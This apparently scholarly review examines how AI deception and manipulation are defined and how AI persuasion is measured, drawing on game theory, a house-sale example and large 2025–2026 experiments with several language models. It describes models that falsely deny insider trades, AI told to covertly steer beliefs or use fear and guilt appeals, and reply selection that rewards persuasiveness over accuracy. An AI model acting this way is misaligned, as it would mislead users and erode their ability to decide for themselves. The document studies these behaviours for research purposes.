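In their war game, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. The attacker gains 1 by attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone. Either type of defender gains 2 by avoiding an attack. A strong defender gains another 1 by standing firm, and a weak defender gains another 1 by retreating. In one equilibrium, both types of defender stand firm, and the attacker attacks only if the defender retreats.

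A weak defender who stands firm deceives the attacker, who acts as though the defender were strong. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, a 2023 paper using the same approach, explains how to test the defender's intention. If the attacker were certain not to attack, a weak defender would retreat, so the defender must be standing firm to prevent the attack.

The same defender is neutral under Abdulhai and colleagues' outcome regret. An attacker relying only on the nine-to-one odds would also have held back, so the bluff leaves the attacker no worse off than that baseline, though worse off by 1 than under honest signalling. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) uses another baseline, the choice of an agent who reasons well enough to recognise the deception.

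Suppose Sam mentions only the garage and the garden because he wants Luca to visit. By Ward and colleagues' definition, Sam deceives Luca about whether the house has all three features. Luca visits, as he would if he knew the house had all three, but he would stay at home if he knew it didn't. Luca therefore counts as believing that it has all three, although he gives this a probability of only 1/2. The definition of belief already depends on a decision, but deception doesn't require Luca to be worse off.

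The definition excludes honest mistakes. A tennis umpire who wrongly believes that a ball was in doesn't deceive the player by saying so. A submarine crew that sends another crew the correct location of a minefield also doesn't deceive them if noise garbles the message.

For language models, *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) similarly requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. A tendency to give false answers isn't enough to show this, as *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) explains with the example of a model that trades shares. Falsely denying a trade on inside information protects the gains, while falsely admitting to one brings no similar advantage. If the model favours the false denial but not the false admission, that is evidence that the benefit of misleading people influences its answers.

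### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It treats deception as a special case, because manipulation doesn't have to create a false belief. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane could tell you about real recent crashes.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. For example, a video recommender that is rewarded for viewing time could increase its reward by making users' habits more predictable. It may never learn to do this, so an incentive alone doesn't establish manipulation. A system can also learn to manipulate people by imitating human-written text. Carroll and colleagues therefore think that looking only at the system's objective, as Kenton and colleagues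 suggest, will often not be enough.

A system has intent, in their sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. Without this condition, a definition would also cover a system that manipulates someone once by accident while trying out different actions. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, especially in systems whose models of the world are hidden inside a neural network.

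Like Leturc and Bonnet, Carroll and colleagues use covertness to separate manipulation from open influence. They call open influence persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they don't. It is less clear what people have to be unaware of for influence to count as covert. For example, Luca may know that Sam earns a commission on visits without noticing that Sam avoided the subject of the basement.

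Whether influence counts as harmful depends on the baseline, as it did for the prosecutor and the judge. If the baseline is a person's original beliefs, any change looks harmful, even when a news service keeps someone well informed. Some researchers instead estimate how people would have changed without the system, but they still have to decide whether "without the system" means random recommendations, a competitor's service or no service at all. Franke and van Rooij leave harm out and count all intentional influence as manipulation, but this would include a program that chooses maths exercises to help students learn.

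Several recent papers combine a broad definition of manipulation with a simple measure of belief change. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward a hidden objective, but uses belief shift to evaluate its effects. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) recommends recording the direction and size of such shifts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures beliefs and behaviour separately, and counts a belief as flipped if it crosses 50 on a 0-to-100 scale in the direction the researchers were testing. This midpoint, like the threshold for belief in the chatbot dialogue about the assassination plan, isn't tied to a particular decision.

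### Estimating what the user believes and wants

Most of these definitions require a system or its designer to know things about the user that neither can observe directly. Sam's selective statement leaves Luca 1 unit worse off, but another buyer who needs only a garage and a garden would gain 2 units from it. Someone with Luca's needs who assigns a dry basement a probability of only 0.1 would stay at home and lose nothing. To tell these people apart, the system would have to estimate both their beliefs and their preferences.

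One response is to assume a simple listener, and Abdulhai and colleagues suggest a naive one who doesn't expect deception. They argue that this assumption can be useful even if it is wrong. It suits a designer who wants to protect trusting users, but it can be wrong about more suspicious ones. For example, if Luca took Sam's silence about the basement as a sign of damp, he would stay at home. The assumption also doesn't specify what Luca needs.

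A language model can also estimate beliefs from the conversation, as in Abdulhai and colleagues' later work. Their listeners were also language models, and the human raters judged how deceptive each conversation was, not what a real person would have believed after it. The agreement with human ratings therefore doesn't show that the estimates would be accurate for real users.

We can also infer beliefs from choices, but Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify those beliefs. If a buyer would visit the house whatever its basement is like, we cannot infer from his visit what he believes about the basement.

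Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and have its recommender take the answer into account. It could also ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. This bases the judgment on users' stated wishes, but a platform may not want to follow wishes that reduce its profits. People are also unreliable at reporting covert influence, and asking whether a system changed their behaviour may encourage them to say yes.

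Designers can reduce how much they need to know about a user. If they know the user is deciding whether to accept an offer, they can apply Sobel's test for that kind of decision, which requires knowing which offers the user would find acceptable but not how much the user would gain or lose. They can also change the system's incentives, for example by training it with a model of the world in which its outputs have no effect on the user's state. This may discourage manipulation without requiring an estimate of each user's beliefs, but designers can't use it to determine whether a particular message harmed someone.

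Better estimates can also make manipulation easier. Abdulhai and colleagues warn that their definitions could be especially dangerous in targeted deceptive advertising. A seller who knows exactly what Luca believes and needs can work out which facts to omit.

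## Measuring AI persuasion by attitudes and by actions

Researchers can measure an AI system's influence on people without estimating what each person believes and needs. They can ask people to rate a statement before and after a conversation, or record what people do afterwards. Several large experiments in 2025 and 2026 used one or both methods.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations with 6,923 people recruited online. In the attitude experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy stances from 0 to 100. They then talked for a median of 14 minutes with an AI system or a human who argued for the stance, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political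 topic. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade by giving information.

The table shows the results in points on the scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
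| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did paid research beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (−0.5 to 2.5).

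AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages and delays of human length (a difference of 0.0, from −1.7 to 1.6). The AI systems normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the number of checkable factual claims AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it delivers. But the coached debaters made only about five checkable claims per conversation and still matched the limited AI, so the number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation.

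Most of the effect had faded when 2,782 participants rated their stances again in September 2026, a median of ten months later. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9).

### What a shift in attitude measures

An attitude shift is a closeness-based measure whose target is agreement with a stance the researchers choose. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of scale with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers wrote both liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning stances on topics such as immigration, so two conversations that pushed people in opposite directions could both count as successes. The scale therefore can't show whether anyone's opinion became more accurate.

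An average shift also doesn't show how many people moved. If the average is 12 points, everyone may have moved 12 points, or one person in five may have moved 60 and the rest not at all. In the debater study, 48% of people who initially opposed a stance supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. A campaign may care more about these figures than about the average, though crossing the midpoint of an attitude scale doesn't necessarily change a person's vote.

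The scale is still useful for comparing methods of persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points (1.84 to 2.75) to the effect of telling it to be persuasive. Giving it information about the participant added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64). A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13). One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift.

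Hackenburg and colleagues also used attitude change to select what the AI said. They trained a second model to predict how persuasive each candidate reply would be, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.32 points to the effect of the open-source models. A developer who does this rewards influence directly, whether or not the new opinion is true or useful to the person who holds it.

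### Donations and petitions

The debater study also included an experiment on charitable giving with 2,888 people. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, some to canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for Save the Children, and some to an AI about a neutral topic. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). Claude's effect was about three times as large, although the canvassers' wide interval makes that ratio uncertain. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

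A donation shows what someone did, but not whether it served her own aims. Suppose a donor wants to help children, and Claude tells her accurately what a pound can achieve. She may be better off, by her own preferences, after talking to it. But if she would have preferred another charity after hearing about both, donating to this one leaves her worse off, though the researchers would record the same amount in both cases.

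In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave participants a choice of this kind. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults in two experiments, using models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4. In the first experiment, participants could let the organisation behind a petition keep money they had raised, or switch it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. Talking to a persuasive AI made them 11.3 percentage points more likely to let the organisation keep it than talking to an AI about a neutral topic. For a participant who wanted to do as much good as possible per pound, that may have been a mistake, but we can't tell from the choice alone what she wanted.

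The main action in both experiments was signing a real petition with a name and email address. The AI conversations raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second (p < 0.001 for both). A signature remains on the petition even if the signer's opinion later drifts back.

An investment task in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* shows that a decision-based test would also need a way to tell whether people chose well. UK participants chose an investment strategy and could then keep an extra £1 or stake it on that strategy. They would get back £2 if the investment grew, £1 if it stagnated and 50 pence if it declined. For someone who cares only about expected money, staking the £1 pays if growth is more than half as likely as decline. Across the three countries in the study, 62% of people staked the bonus after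 talking to an AI instructed to manipulate them, compared with 52% of those who read information cards instead. The AI may have led some of them to a better choice, but the funds were fictional and no investment took place, so the researchers had no real returns to compare the choices with.

### Whether attitudes and actions give the same ranking

AI beat the canvassers on both measures, by 5.9 points on the attitude scale and by 14.7 pence in donations (11.3 to 18.1). However, the researchers gave it different instructions for the two tasks. For donations, they told it to explain what individual gifts achieve. The results therefore don't show that the same method works best for both.

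The petition experiments tested this more directly by measuring attitudes and signatures in the same people. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, but both are imprecise because they rest on so few data points. A rough 95% interval for the second runs from −0.6 to 0.8.

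Of the eight strategies, giving people facts about the issue was among the best for increasing support, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Letting the model combine all the strategies increased signing the most, by 23.7 points. A campaign that chose its strategy by attitude scores could therefore have picked the worst one for signatures, although that strategy still had about two thirds of the best one's effect.

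Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. A supporter can decide to sign without changing her mind about the issue, so a measure of how far her attitude moved would miss the influence.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* allows a similar comparison across three domains. Its 10,101 participants, from the UK, the US and India, talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side. The table gives odds ratios for conversations in which the model had instructions to use manipulative techniques. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of an outcome (its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen) were twice as high as with the cards.

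| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief moved to the model's side | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
| Signed a petition or agreed to see an adviser | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) |
| Committed money | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

The effects on beliefs and on money were largest in finance, but the effect on signing a petition or seeing an adviser was largest in policy. In health, the model changed beliefs without a detectable effect on either action. These comparisons are rough because the tasks differed between domains. The first row covers only people who began on the other side, while the other rows cover everyone.

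The two kinds of measure can also rank populations differently. On health and policy, Indian participants were more likely to act than those in the other countries, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often.

### Whether the claims were true

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate their accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% of the claims met that threshold.

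Methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting replies for their predicted persuasiveness lowered the accuracy of the open-source models by 2.2 percentage points.

The false claims may have been a side effect rather than the reason the models persuaded people. Telling a Llama model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But in all three experiments, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims.

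Participants in the debater study were poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

Checking claims one by one also misses selective truth, such as Sam's accurate but misleading description of the house.

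### Persuasion or manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* treats manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. On this account, manipulation always harms the person's decision-making process, even when it fails, but it harms the outcome only if it changes a belief or action in a way that goes against the person's interests.

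The researchers measured the outcome by changes in belief and behaviour, without testing whether those changes were against anyone's interests. They call this "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments can produce the same changes. To measure the process, they used a language model to look for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the AI's responses contained a cue when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds or got them to sign a petition.

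The cue counts are uncertain because the language model that detected the cues was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of mostly difficult ones. A higher count also doesn't imply more influence, since appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief.

The three studies by Hackenburg and colleagues measure persuasion but don't separate manipulation from it. In the petition experiments, the researchers told every persuasive AI to hide its intent. Some of these conversations might therefore count as manipulation under Leturc and Bonnet's definition, which requires concealment, even if every claim the AI made was true. Since no participant talked to an AI that announced its purpose, the results don't show how much the concealment contributed to the persuasion.

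The comparison groups also limit what the experiments can show about harm. Comparing persuasion with a neutral chat shows how much it changed people's choices, but those choices may have improved because people learned something relevant. Comparing it with one-sided cards could understate the harm, because the cards may mislead people too. None of these experiments had a group that heard an accurate case for both sides. A better test of harm would include one and record what participants wanted from the decision. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that the benefits of AI persuasion depend on what it replaces, because much ordinary political advocacy is also selective or misleading.

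Research ethics also limit what anyone can observe directly. The manipulation study used invented funds, supplements and non-profits because its researchers could not justify causing real harm, so no participant could lose savings or take an unsuitable supplement.
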